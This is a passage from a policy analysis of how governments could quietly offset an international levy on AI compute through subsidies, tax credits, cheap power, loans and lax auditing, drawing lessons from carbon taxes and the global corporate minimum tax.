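Analysts first calculate each country's carbon dioxide emissions from its energy use, broken down by fuel and sector. They then find the fuel and carbon taxes that each group of users pays on April 1 of the year studied, after exemptions, reduced rates and refunds, and convert both into euros per ton. For emissions covered by a trading system, they add the year's average permit price. The total is the effective carbon rate. To get the net rate, they subtract government payments that lower the pre-tax price of fuel.

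Suppose a country taxes diesel at €0.40 a liter, or about €150 per ton of carbon dioxide. If truckers can reclaim €0.10 a liter, their rate falls to €112 per ton. A carbon tax of €20 per ton raises it to €132, and a payment of €0.05 a liter to fuel suppliers, who pass it on in lower prices, cuts it to €113. If truckers produce a fifth of the country's emissions and nobody else pays a carbon price, the average across all the country's emissions is about €23 per ton.

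The newest net rates are for 2023 and cover 78 economies. The OECD (2025), in its inventory of support for fossil fuels, reports that fuel taxes contributed an average of €12.95 per ton, permits €4.88 and carbon taxes €0.86, for a total of about €18.70. Subsidies reduced this by about €3.80, more than four times what carbon taxes added, leaving a net rate of €14.90. A 7 percent cut in the average fuel tax would have offset the average carbon tax.

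The average net rate has fallen by a fifth since 2021, from €18.60 to €14.90. Permit prices rose a little and carbon taxes hardly changed. Fuel taxes fell by about €1.50, so larger subsidies account for the remaining €2 or more. An observer who tracked only carbon taxes and permit prices would have missed the decline.

The net rate has gaps that a government could use:

- It leaves out value-added tax, even where a government charges a reduced rate on energy, because measuring the effect would require price data that often do not exist.
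- It leaves out taxes on electricity and on the extraction of oil, gas and coal.
- It covers only prices, so a weaker efficiency standard would not show up.
- It subtracts only payments that lower fuel prices, which seems to exclude the EU's compensation for electricity costs.

The figures also arrive late. The OECD updates them every two years, and the 2023 figures use subsidy data from 2022. A three-month tax cut like Germany's could begin and end between two measurements.

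The figures also depend on the cooperation of the governments they describe. At the request of the United States, the OECD (2025) removed the country's data for 2023 and earlier years from its reports on fossil fuel support. The OECD also warns that its inventory has more information on countries with more transparent budgets, which can make an open government look more generous to fossil fuels than a secretive one. Reviews of the kind Aldy and colleagues propose would have the same problem if they relied on published budgets, since a government could look better by publishing less.

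### Emissions that nobody counts

Haites and colleagues studied 17 carbon taxes in 12 jurisdictions and found no jurisdiction that regularly reports how many tons of emissions it taxes. They suspect that governments care mainly about collecting the money. Fuel suppliers report on their tax returns how much fuel they sold and how much tax they owe, but not the emissions, although a government could easily calculate them.

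Haites and colleagues therefore had to estimate taxed emissions by dividing each tax's revenue by its rate. If a country collected $200 million at $20 per ton, they inferred that it had taxed 10 million tons. This method is reasonable for their purpose, which was to see whether emissions rose or fell, but it cannot detect offsetting. If the country exempted half of those emissions, revenue would drop to $100 million and the estimate to 5 million tons, all of which would appear to have been taxed at the full rate. Discounts distort the estimate in the same way. A Swedish factory that paid a quarter of the general rate would appear to have emitted only a quarter as much as it did.

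Most carbon trading systems have an independent count of emissions, because companies have to surrender permits for verified tons and the authorities publish the results. A government has to add up the tons to enforce a cap, but it can run a carbon tax without doing so.

The little evidence on collection is reassuring. Sweden reports that evasion of its carbon tax is about 1 percent, and the United Kingdom estimates about 2 percent for its energy taxes, both well below the rates for other taxes. These are the governments' own figures, and both countries have strong tax agencies. The figures fit the argument that finance ministries want the revenue. They also suggest that, at least in these two countries, governments that want to spare a company do it through the law rather than by ignoring evasion.

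A broader search for covert cancellation would need a complete record of the policies that affect emissions, and none existed in 2022. The IMF/OECD's *Delivering Climate Mitigation under Diverse National Policy Approaches* (2022) warned that gaps in the evidence undermine trust between countries and raise the risk that some will free-ride. The absence of proven cases is therefore weak evidence of how often governments covertly cancel carbon taxes.

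Carbon taxes also have a more basic limit as evidence. Haites and colleagues note that nobody has yet tried to harmonize a carbon tax across several jurisdictions. No government has therefore had the chance to sign one and then cheat on it. Corporate taxation is a closer test because a large group of competing countries did agree on a common rate.

### A common floor under corporate tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. They wanted to limit how far countries would cut tax rates to compete for companies and for profits that were moved mainly on paper. The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, and many countries, including most EU members, began to apply them in 2024.

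A group first calculates its effective tax rate in each country:

effective tax rate = taxes counted ÷ income counted

If the result is below 15 percent, the group owes a top-up tax that makes up the difference. Part of the income is exempt from the top-up, and the exempt amount grows with the company's payroll and physical assets in the country. The examples below leave out this exemption.

The country where the profits arise may collect the top-up tax first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country may, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may. A low-tax country therefore gains little from lax collection, because another country can take the money. Carbon taxes have no such mechanism. The minimum tax's mechanism works because a multinational has operations and assets in several countries, so a government that feels cheated can charge the company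 instead of punishing the country.

The mechanism is much less effective when a government collects money and then gives it back, and the result depends on the form of the payment. The rules treat an ordinary tax credit, which is worthless to a company that owes no tax, as a reduction in tax. A refundable credit pays cash to a company whose tax bill is too small to use it. If the government has to pay within four years, the rules treat the credit as income. The reasoning is that such a credit resembles a government grant, which accountants also count as income, and that a country supporting research through tax credits should not fare worse than one that pays grants directly.

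Suppose a company earns $1 billion in a country with a 15 percent tax rate, and the government gives it a $60 million credit that is free of ordinary tax.

| | Taxes counted | Income counted | Effective rate | Top-up | Net payment by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | $150m | $1,000m | 15% | $0 | $150m |
| Ordinary credit | $90m | $1,000m | 9% | $60m | $150m |
| Refundable credit | $150m | $1,060m | 14.2% | $9m | $99m |

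The top-up takes back all of the ordinary credit but only 15 percent of the refundable one. With the refundable credit, the company keeps $51 million and in effect pays 9.9 percent on its original profit, while the official calculation shows 15 percent after the top-up. A government could restore an old tax rate of 5 percent with a refundable credit of about $118 million.

### Countries that gave the money back

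Ireland used this arithmetic to adjust its research credit, which had long been worth 25 percent of a company's research spending. It first changed the payment schedule so that the credit would count as refundable under the new rules. Then, from January 2024, when its 15 percent minimum tax took effect, it raised the credit to 30 percent. Michael McGrath, then finance minister, said in his budget speech that the increase would preserve the credit's net value for companies subject to the minimum tax. A large company that loses 15 percent of a 30 percent credit keeps 25.5 percent, about what it had before.

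Singapore announced a refundable investment credit in 2024, a year before its top-up tax began. The credit covers up to half of a company's qualifying spending, and the government pays any unused part in cash within four years. Vietnam started charging a top-up tax in 2024 and, at the end of that year, created a fund that makes cash grants to large high-technology investors, financed partly by the new tax. In May 2025, voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, home of the drug companies Roche and Novartis, approved a package that uses the additional revenue mainly to support innovation by companies.

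The minimum tax rules guard against this by disqualifying a country's top-up tax if the country also provides benefits related to it. Deciding whether a benefit is related takes judgment about the circumstances, including whether only companies subject to the minimum tax can receive it. Ireland's credit is open to any company that does research, and small companies, which the minimum tax does not affect, also gained from the increase. A government that wants to help a few large companies can therefore reduce the legal risk by helping others too, at some additional cost.

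These countries did not nullify the agreement. A company gets the Irish credit only by spending money on research, so the credit gives it no reason to shift paper profits to Ireland, one of the practices the minimum tax was meant to discourage. Ireland also introduced the credit many years before the agreement, for domestic reasons. The credit did restore part of the advantage that companies had enjoyed from locating real activity in Ireland. Countries continued to compete on tax, but with subsidies instead of low rates.

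### The changes of January 2026

In January 2026, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups headquartered there from some top-up taxes, on the ground that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. A country can still charge these groups a top-up on profits they earn within its borders, but no longer on profits they earn elsewhere. The exemption removed much of the backstop against lax collection for these groups, because if the country where they earn a profit does not charge the top-up, other countries can no longer charge it instead.

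A second change lets a company count part of an ordinary credit as tax paid if the credit rewards spending or the volume of production. The usual limit is 5.5 percent of the company's payroll or depreciation in the country, whichever is larger. If the company in the example had a payroll of $400 million and less depreciation than that, it could count $22 million of its $60 million ordinary credit. Its counted taxes would rise from $90 million to $112 million, the top-up would fall to $38 million, and it would pay $128 million overall instead of $150 million. Companies with expensive equipment can count more because their depreciation is higher.

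The minimum tax is better evidence for offsetting than anything in the history of carbon taxes, because competing governments agreed on a common rate and several then returned part of the money to the companies that paid it. The parallel is still imperfect, because the minimum tax applies to profit rather than a harmful activity and its rules permitted refundable credits from the beginning. Ireland's finance minister announced what the country was doing, so nobody had to uncover it. If an agreement banned all such refunds, governments could no longer return the money openly, but we cannot tell from carbon taxes or the minimum tax how many would then look for a hidden way to do it.

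## How a state could refund an AI levy to its own companies

A government could refund an AI levy through existing aid programs. Many governments already help AI companies pay for electricity, buildings and chips, and they could increase this aid after signing an agreement or leave it in place. The aid weakens a levy more if it lowers the price of the next unit of compute and if it is large relative to the levy.

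A company's next unit of compute can be another hour on a chip it already owns or another chip. At one kilowatt per H100 and a power price of $60 per megawatt-hour, an hour on a chip uses 6 cents of electricity, while the same hour rents for about $2. Few owners would leave a chip idle to save 6 cents, so the amount of compute a company uses depends mostly on how many chips it buys. A government that pays part of the price of every chip is therefore providing a marginal subsidy, even if it pays nothing for the hours the chip later runs.

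### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

A site with 1 gigawatt of servers can be used to compare different kinds of aid. At full load it uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the capital cost of such a site at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, land and other equipment.

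A company has to recover that money over the life of the equipment, with a return for its investors. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers by 0.24 and the price of buildings by 0.13 to get a yearly cost. At those rates, the hardware costs $7.2 billion a year and the rest $1.8 billion. Electricity brings the total to about $9.5 billion a year, excluding smaller costs such as staff and maintenance.

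The size of the levy has to be an assumption. Tom Steyer proposed a token tax while running for governor of California, but according to Bloomberg Government he said only that it would be "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. The calculations here use a small levy of 10 percent of the site's yearly cost, or $955 million, and a large one of 100 percent, which would double the price of compute.

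### Cheap electricity

Halving the power price would save the site $263 million a year, offsetting 28 percent of the small levy. The discount lowers both the hourly cost of running the chips and the cost of owning an additional one.

The result depends on the price of equipment and how long it lasts. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. At $35 billion, the discount would cancel about 34 percent of the small levy, and at $60 billion, about 20 percent. Chip life makes a similar difference in Epoch AI's model, where the yearly cost is $13 billion if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

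An electricity subsidy can offset more of a levy when power prices are higher. The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn expects a gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to spend $1.3 billion a year on power and lose about six times as much to hardware depreciation, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Halving that power bill would cancel about 70 percent of a 10 percent levy on the two costs combined.

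Chinese local governments have reportedly offered a discount of this size. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) describes cuts of up to half for some of the country's largest data centers if they use domestic chips. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* names the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Both outlets rely on one Financial Times report, which cited unnamed sources, so having two articles does not make the details more certain.

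The provinces seem to have wanted to make up for worse hardware. Wccftech, drawing on the same report, says Chinese chips are 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They would therefore need 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. With electricity at half price, a company using them would pay 71 to 100 percent of what it would have paid to run H20s at full price. But a company that cannot buy Nvidia chips can only use domestic ones, and the discount makes all of those cheaper to run.

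A discount on electricity could cancel more of a levy in China than in the United States because Chinese chips use so much power. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a large AI server system, costs about $8 million and draws nearly 600 kilowatts. The article estimates construction at $2.4 billion for 400 megawatts, which adds about $3.6 million per system. Tom's Hardware reports a discounted power price of 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, which implies a full price of about 11 cents.

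With Epoch AI's factors, one system then costs about $3 million a year, including $590,000 for electricity at the full price. A 10 percent levy would add $298,000. A Chinese company that received the full discount would save $294,000, which would offset almost all of the levy.

The qualifying sites may be fairly small by American standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the world. The provinces also pay cash incentives that could cover about a year of a data center's running costs, according to Tom's Hardware. If the cash does not depend on later use, it is a lump-sum transfer.

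### Tax breaks on equipment

In the United States, state governments provide the most widespread support. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counts 36 states with tax incentives for data centers. Most of them exempt equipment from sales tax, often only if the project is large enough. Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million, while New York has no minimum.

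Virginia exempts server equipment and software from a 5.3 percent sales tax. On $30 billion of hardware, the exemption saves operators $1.59 billion at purchase, or about $382 million a year over the life of the servers. The annual saving offsets 40 percent of the small levy, much more than halving the power price does. The exemption also applies when operators replace equipment, and Hong notes that some equipment lasts as little as three years.

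The saving may be larger where local sales taxes are high. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeal could raise data-center costs by 7 percent or more. At the capital cost used here, 7 percent is about $630 million a year, or two-thirds of the small levy.

These exemptions have cost far more than the states expected:

| State | Earlier forecast | Later figure |
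|---|---|---|
| Virginia | up to $1.54 million a year | about $1.9 billion a year |
| Georgia | $327 million for the current fiscal year | $2.5 billion for the same year |
| Ohio | $136 million for 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| Texas | about $180 million for a two-year budget | more than $3 billion for the same budget |

Virginia's forecast dates from 2008, when the legislature created the exemption. Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it* reports that operators declared $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal 2025, on which they would have owed $1.76 billion in tax. Georgia revised its figure after only eight months, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The Ohio figures come from CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more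 than expected*, and the Texas figures come from Truthout's *Texas’s Tax Breaks for Data Centers May Be Largest for Any State*.

The forecasts failed because the legislatures had set a rate of relief rather than a fixed amount. When companies bought more chips, the aid grew with their purchases without a vote. A fixed grant would have cost Georgia $327 million regardless of how many data centers arrived.

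Governments can also let companies deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner. A July 2025 US law permanently restored the right to deduct the full price of most equipment in the first year. Congress's tax analysts estimated the cost at about $360 billion over ten years across all industries.

Companies usually deduct the cost of servers over six tax years. Letting them deduct it all at once is worth about 2.6 percent of the purchase price, at an interest rate of 8 percent and the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent. For the gigawatt site, this comes to $187 million a year, a fifth of the small levy. The tax benefit grows with each server a company buys, so it lowers the effective price of adding another.

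Unprofitable companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no tax bill to reduce, but they can rent chips from a profitable company that claims the deduction. If that company has competitors, it passes on some of the saving in lower rents.

### Compute vouchers and publicly funded chips

A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting chips. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of them. Shenzhen announced a similar program in late 2024, with up to 500 million yuan a year. Shenzhen's vouchers cover up to half of a training contract, with a limit of 10 million yuan for each company.

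Below the limit, the voucher is an almost pure marginal subsidy because it halves the price of each additional hour of chip time. A start-up that rents chips at $2 an hour pays only $1, so a 10 percent levy of 20 cents would still leave it paying far less than the original price. But a company reaches the limit once its contract is worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), which rents roughly 160 chips for a year. A leading AI company, the kind a government would most want to protect from the levy, uses many thousands of chips, so the voucher gives it only a fixed sum that is tiny compared with its computing bill.

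India subsidizes access to a shared pool of chips. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, part of it for computing. By late 2025 the program offered more than 38,000 AI chips at an average of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour, and paid up to 40 percent of the cost for eligible users. The program lowers the price of each additional hour until the user exhausts its allocation, after which the user pays the market price, including any levy.

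The European Union plans to help build the sites themselves. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Under its plans, public money would cover up to about a third of the capital cost, and private investors would provide the rest.

A public subsidy covering a third of the gigawatt site's capital cost would be worth $3 billion a year, more than three times the small levy. Even a 10 percent capital subsidy would cancel 94 percent of that levy. But the European program would support only a fixed number of sites, so a company that wanted to build a sixth site would pay the full price. The program would lower the effective price of compute generally only if the Commission kept funding whatever companies wanted to build.

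### Loans, guarantees and state ownership

A government can make chips cheaper for a company, without paying for them itself, by lending to the company at a low interest rate or promising to repay its lenders if it defaults. A private deal suggests how much such a promise can lower the interest rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the part without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent.

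If a company repays $30 billion in equal installments over five years, the lower rate saves it about $540 million a year, 56 percent of the small levy. Epoch AI treats the gap between the two rates as an upper bound on the value of the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders also have first claim on repayment. A state guarantee could be worth about as much to a company with similar credit. The guarantee would lower the price of the next chip if it covered every loan the company took out for chips, but not if it covered one loan of a fixed size. The government would pay only if the company defaulted, so it might pay nothing for years.

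Gulf governments more often finance companies they own. In January 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed on outline terms to lend up to $1.2 billion to Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The money would go toward up to 250 megawatts of data centers. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $11 billion including chips, so the loan would cover roughly a ninth of the cost.

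State ownership could be worth more to the company than the loan. If servers last five years, an owner that only wants its money back needs $6 billion a year from $30 billion of hardware, compared with the $7.2 billion implied by Epoch AI's factor. If the state forgoes that return, the company saves $1.2 billion a year, more than it would pay under the small levy. A state fund could justify this as patient investment in a young industry, and no government department would have to pay a subsidy.

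Other equity investments have little to do with the price of compute. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid less than the market price, using money from grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel therefore had to give up shares for money it would otherwise have received without giving up any. If a government instead paid $10 billion for shares worth $6 billion, the company would receive a lump-sum transfer of $4 billion.

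### Contracts, land and lax auditing

Governments also buy AI services. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anything the department pays above the market price for each answer or hour of computing is a marginal subsidy on the units it buys, but it does not make compute cheaper for the company's other work. Even if the department spent the full $200 million on a contract in one year, that would equal about 2 percent of the yearly cost of a gigawatt site.

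Free land is worth little to a data center developer. A thousand acres at $250,000 an acre would cost $250 million, less than 1 percent of the site's capital cost. A grid connection can be worth much more. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing stresses that a site with a large power connection and permits is not interchangeable with an empty field. A government that moved its national champion to the front of the grid connection queue would save the company months of waiting without spending anything.

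Some of the cost of connecting data centers falls on other electricity customers. Faivre and Cen describe how utilities build for expected demand and may charge households for the cost when that demand does not appear. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to upgrade transmission lines in Ohio and four other states, and the upgrades also benefit other customers. Aid with a connection lowers the cost of building another site but has no effect on running chips that are already installed.

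Lax auditing would reduce what a company expected to pay on each unit it didn't report. No common AI levy exists, so there are no documented cases of a government overlooking a company's failure to pay one. Tax agencies can also lose the capacity to audit for reasons unrelated to AI. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025.

The design of the levy determines how much auditors have to find. Virginia's utilities must show the state's new electricity tax on each data center's bill, according to The National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). A company that buys power from the grid would have difficulty underreporting its use because the utility has its own meter readings. A company that generates its own power might be able to underreport more easily if nobody inspected its meters.

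### Companies short of cash and companies that spend for rank

In the earlier example, the company paid $60 a unit under the $40 levy and could borrow enough to buy 40 units for $2,400. If it instead has only $1,500 and cannot borrow, it buys 25 units. A fixed grant of $600 lets it buy 35, and a grant of $900 lets it buy 40. Any more money goes to its shareholders, because the forty-first unit is worth less than $60 to the company. The grant therefore raises use, but never above what a company with enough cash would buy under the levy alone.

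A company behaves differently if its managers, or the government behind it, want the largest model in the world and put every available dollar into compute. With a budget of $2,400 a year, it uses 120 units at $20 each without the levy, and 40 units at $60 each with it. Suppose the government refunds each year's levy as a fixed sum the following year. The first refund of $1,600 lets the company use about 67 units. It pays more levy on those, so the next refund is larger and lets it use about 84. Over time its use climbs back toward 120 units.

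For a company like this, the refund undoes the levy even if the company never considers how its choices will affect next year's refund. Making the refund a lump sum therefore doesn't preserve the levy's effect. A treaty that allowed lump-sum refunds would have to assume that national AI champions weigh the cost of each additional chip.

Recent spending does not settle whether companies are spending to outrank their rivals, because companies that expected large profits from AI in a few years would spend the same way. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow. Spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash flow by about 23 percent, The Decoder reports, which put spending on course to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from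 about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*.

The figures also do not show that these companies are short of money. All five are profitable, and Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares. Anthropic had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion building program, yet Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion in debt financing from investors for the program. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term.

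A fixed grant would therefore probably do little to relieve a cash shortage at the leading American companies. It could matter more to a national champion in a country with smaller capital markets, or to an American company if investors lost confidence. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a $1 billion grant would buy a site of about 23 megawatts, or roughly 23,000 H100-equivalents.

### Subsidies older than the levy

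Most of the programs described above already exist, although the calculations so far have treated each subsidy as a response to the levy. A government could therefore sign a treaty, change nothing, and still have companies that pay less for compute than the levy was meant to make them pay.

The Virginia exemption, for example, lowers the yearly cost of the gigawatt site from about $9.93 billion to $9.55 billion. A levy of $955 million then raises it to $10.5 billion. Companies pay the whole levy on top of the price from the day before the treaty, but only $573 million more than the price without subsidies. Measured against that unsubsidized price, the exemption has canceled 40 percent of the levy without any new act by the state.

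Even an estimate of what compute costs can include a subsidy. Epoch AI's model of a typical American data center sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt the equipment. An inspector who took the model's total as the normal price of compute would therefore not count the exemption as a subsidy.

Both baselines have a reasonable defense. If a treaty is meant to make companies pay for the full harm they cause, the price level matters, so older subsidies should count. If the parties only want each country to add the same restraint to whatever it does now, they can start from current prices. Countries with generous programs would prefer the second approach, but it would also give governments a reason to raise subsidies during the negotiations to set a higher baseline. The parties could choose a date before the talks began, but they would then need records of old subsidies. Hong cites a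 finding that at least 14 US states do not disclose what their data-center tax breaks cost.

The baseline should be a rate of support rather than an amount of money. When the estimated cost of Georgia's exemption rose, buyers still paid the same effective price for each additional chip. If a treaty froze the amount, Georgia would have to cut its rate of relief whenever companies bought more. Freezing the rate would let the total grow with the industry.

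Some programs that predate any proposal for a levy would automatically refund some of it. Suppose a government pays 40 percent of a start-up's compute bill. At $2 an hour, it pays 80 cents. If the provider adds a 20-cent levy to the hourly price, the government pays 88 cents, refunding 8 cents of the levy. A contract that reimburses all of a company's costs could refund the full 20 cents.

Ending older support can also take years. Virginia's exemption runs until 2035, and about 90 percent of the state's data centers have used it, according to the National Law Review. Ohio's exemption can last up to 15 years for each project. Zach Schiller, an economist and longtime critic of it, told CBS News he doubted the state could legally leave its long-term contracts.

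In both the United States and China, much of this support comes from states or provinces rather than the national government that would sign a treaty. Georgia, for example, could offset part of a levy that the US government had promised other countries it would impose. A federal government that wanted to prevent this could withhold money or tax the benefit away, as Senator Moreno's bill would do.

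Domestic politics sometimes reduces subsidies without any treaty. Collins describes a wave of American states repealing or changing their exemptions. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expect the Texas program to become the most expensive of its kind in the country. The chair of the state senate's finance committee has called the cost unsustainable. Ohio's legislature voted to end its exemption, but the governor vetoed the repeal because he thought the state needed the exemption to attract developers. Under a common levy, every state would have the same reason to keep its support.

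### What today's support could do to a levy

The table applies each kind of aid to the gigawatt site. The figure for the guarantee is an upper bound. The last row assumes that public money covers a third of the capital cost of any site a company wants to build.

| Support | Worth per year | Share of a 10% levy | Share of a 100% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deduction of server costs | $187 million | 20% | 2% |
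| Half-price electricity | $263 million | 28% | 3% |
| Exemption from a 5.3% sales tax | $382 million | 40% | 4% |
| Guarantee for $30 billion of debt | $540 million | 56% | 6% |
| A third of the capital cost | $3 billion | 315% | 31% |

Support on today's scale could fully offset a small levy. The first four forms of support are together worth about $1.37 billion a year, 44 percent more than the levy would collect. No known site receives all four in this form, but an American company could combine the deduction with a state sales-tax exemption and recover 60 percent of a 10 percent levy under existing law. A levy of this size would change little unless the treaty also limited such support.

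The same four programs would cancel only about a seventh of a 100 percent levy, which would double the price of compute. Adding the capital subsidy would bring the total to less than half. A government could still increase its support and pay for it with the levy's revenue. But to cancel the whole levy through the successor to its sales-tax exemption, Virginia would have to give the site 25 times what the exemption is worth, and its legislators already fight over the present cost.

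Lax collection can offset the same share of a levy at any rate. A company that leaves 30 percent of its compute unreported avoids 30 percent of the levy, however high the rate is. A voucher that covers a fixed percentage of the bill, levy included, also offsets a constant share. A higher rate would therefore protect a levy against the subsidies that exist now, but not against a tax agency that did not look for unreported compute.

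## Checking the effective price of compute

To work out what a company pays for one more unit of compute, foreign inspectors would need to know how much compute the company used, how much levy it paid, what aid it received, how much more aid one more unit would have brought, and what compute would have cost without the aid.

Inspectors would also have to measure the price precisely. The gigawatt site from the previous section holds about a million H100-equivalents, which run for 8.76 billion chip-hours a year at about $1.09 each. A 10 percent levy would add about 11 cents per chip-hour. If the government secretly returned half of the levy, inspectors would have to detect a difference of about 5 cents. Under a 100 percent levy, the difference would be about 55 cents, or $4.8 billion a year for this one site, which a government would struggle to hide.

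| Information | Where inspectors could look | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Meters, cloud bills, tax returns | A company that owns its data centers keeps the only records |
| Levy paid | Treasury receipts | Tax agencies keep individual returns secret |
| Aid received | Budgets, tax laws, company accounts | Local governments act separately, and defense ministries act in secret |
| Aid for the next unit | Contracts and program rules | Officials can promise more aid without writing it down |
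| Price without aid | Market prices for chips, power and loans | Some companies design their own chips, and some borrow from state banks |

### Where the information runs out

To check declared use for their token tax, Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running a developer's model count the tokens and report them to the government. If this count from the outside failed, the company would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would audit the system from the inside. Cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one.

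The proposal depends on two companies keeping separate books. When one company is both the cloud provider and the developer, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to it, so it would be auditing itself. Google, for example, trains its models on chips it designed, in data centers it owns.

A company like Google also has no purchase price for its chips that inspectors could look up. It avoids the large markup that Nvidia's customers pay, so its compute may be cheaper than theirs even without government help. Rental prices are a poor substitute because they also cover staff, idle time and profit. At $2 an hour, the rent on a chip is 91 cents more than the cost calculated above, a gap more than eight times the size of the 10 percent levy.

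State ownership raises a different problem. When a sovereign wealth fund puts money into an AI company it owns, inspectors would have to decide what return a private investor would have demanded, and private investors disagree widely about what AI companies are worth.

Defense and intelligence agencies buy AI services under contracts that no foreign inspector will see. The United States publishes the total budget of its national intelligence program, more than $70 billion a year, but almost nothing about how the agencies spend it. One percent of that total would cover nearly three-quarters of a 10 percent levy on the gigawatt site. If an agency overpaid a company for each hour of computing, U.S. partners would have no way of finding out.

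Even with a complete list of payments, inspectors would not know how much extra compute the aid had caused. The OECD's *The Market Implications of Industrial Subsidies* (2025) found that large manufacturers that received subsidies gained world market share, but their investment and productivity did not rise. The effects seemed to differ by type of subsidy. Recipients may have used the money to cut prices or to scare off competitors. Manufacturers are an imperfect guide to AI companies, but the result is a reason not to assume that a dollar of aid always buys an additional dollar's worth of chips.

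### What governments report to the WTO

Members of the World Trade Organization have had to report their subsidies to each other since 1995. The reports for 2025 were due on June 30 of that year. By early October 2025, 117 of the 166 members had sent nothing, according to the OECD, so at most 30 percent had met the deadline. According to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026), 73 members had reported by October 30, 2026, 16 months after the deadline. That is a response rate of 44 percent so far, compared with a final rate of 77 percent for the 1995 round.

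Some of the governments that have not reported their subsidies lack the staff to compile a report. The WTO offers help, but only nine of the 33 members it invited to its next round of assistance had accepted. Other governments submit incomplete reports. Members disagree about what counts as a subsidy, and the OECD notes that some reports have omitted aid from states, provinces and cities, which provide much of the support for data centers.

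WTO members suffer little for failing to report their subsidies, so their record is a poor guide to how governments would comply with a treaty that has penalties. But most members fail to report on time even though they only have to list their subsidies, and don't have to work out the marginal effect of those subsidies or what the price would have been without them.

### Counting what companies receive

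The OECD spent nearly a decade building a database of subsidies that doesn't rely on governments' reports. Its analysts use the accounts of 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups, in 15 industries, to estimate the grants, tax concessions and cheap loans each group has received. This method can detect a city's grant or a state bank's loan even if no government has disclosed it.

The OECD estimates that the companies received $108 billion in aid in 2024, or 1.3 percent of their revenue. The percentage was higher only in 2009, when a recession had cut sales. Companies based in China received three to eight times as much aid, relative to revenue, as companies based in OECD countries. Chinese semiconductor companies received aid worth nearly 10 percent of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a long-run world average of just over 2 percent for the industry. The method can therefore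 detect aid about as large as a modest levy, at least in industries where companies publish accounts.

The database's 15 industries do not include cloud computing or AI development. The database also leaves out support that governments provide by buying shares on generous terms, although the OECD is working to add it. That gap matters for AI because technology companies rely more on equity and less on debt than steelmakers do.

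Companies can also stop publishing their accounts. Three large state-owned groups in China's aerospace and defense industry no longer publish their financial statements online, so the OECD has no 2024 estimate for Chinese aerospace companies. Several Russian manufacturers stopped publishing theirs after the invasion of Ukraine. Many Chinese companies that used to itemize their government grants now report only a total, so readers can't tell whether a grant depended on output. Disclosure rules have become stricter elsewhere. Since 2017, Italy has required companies to publish the subsidies they receive, and in 2021 the US accounting standards board adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose government assistance in the notes to their accounts.

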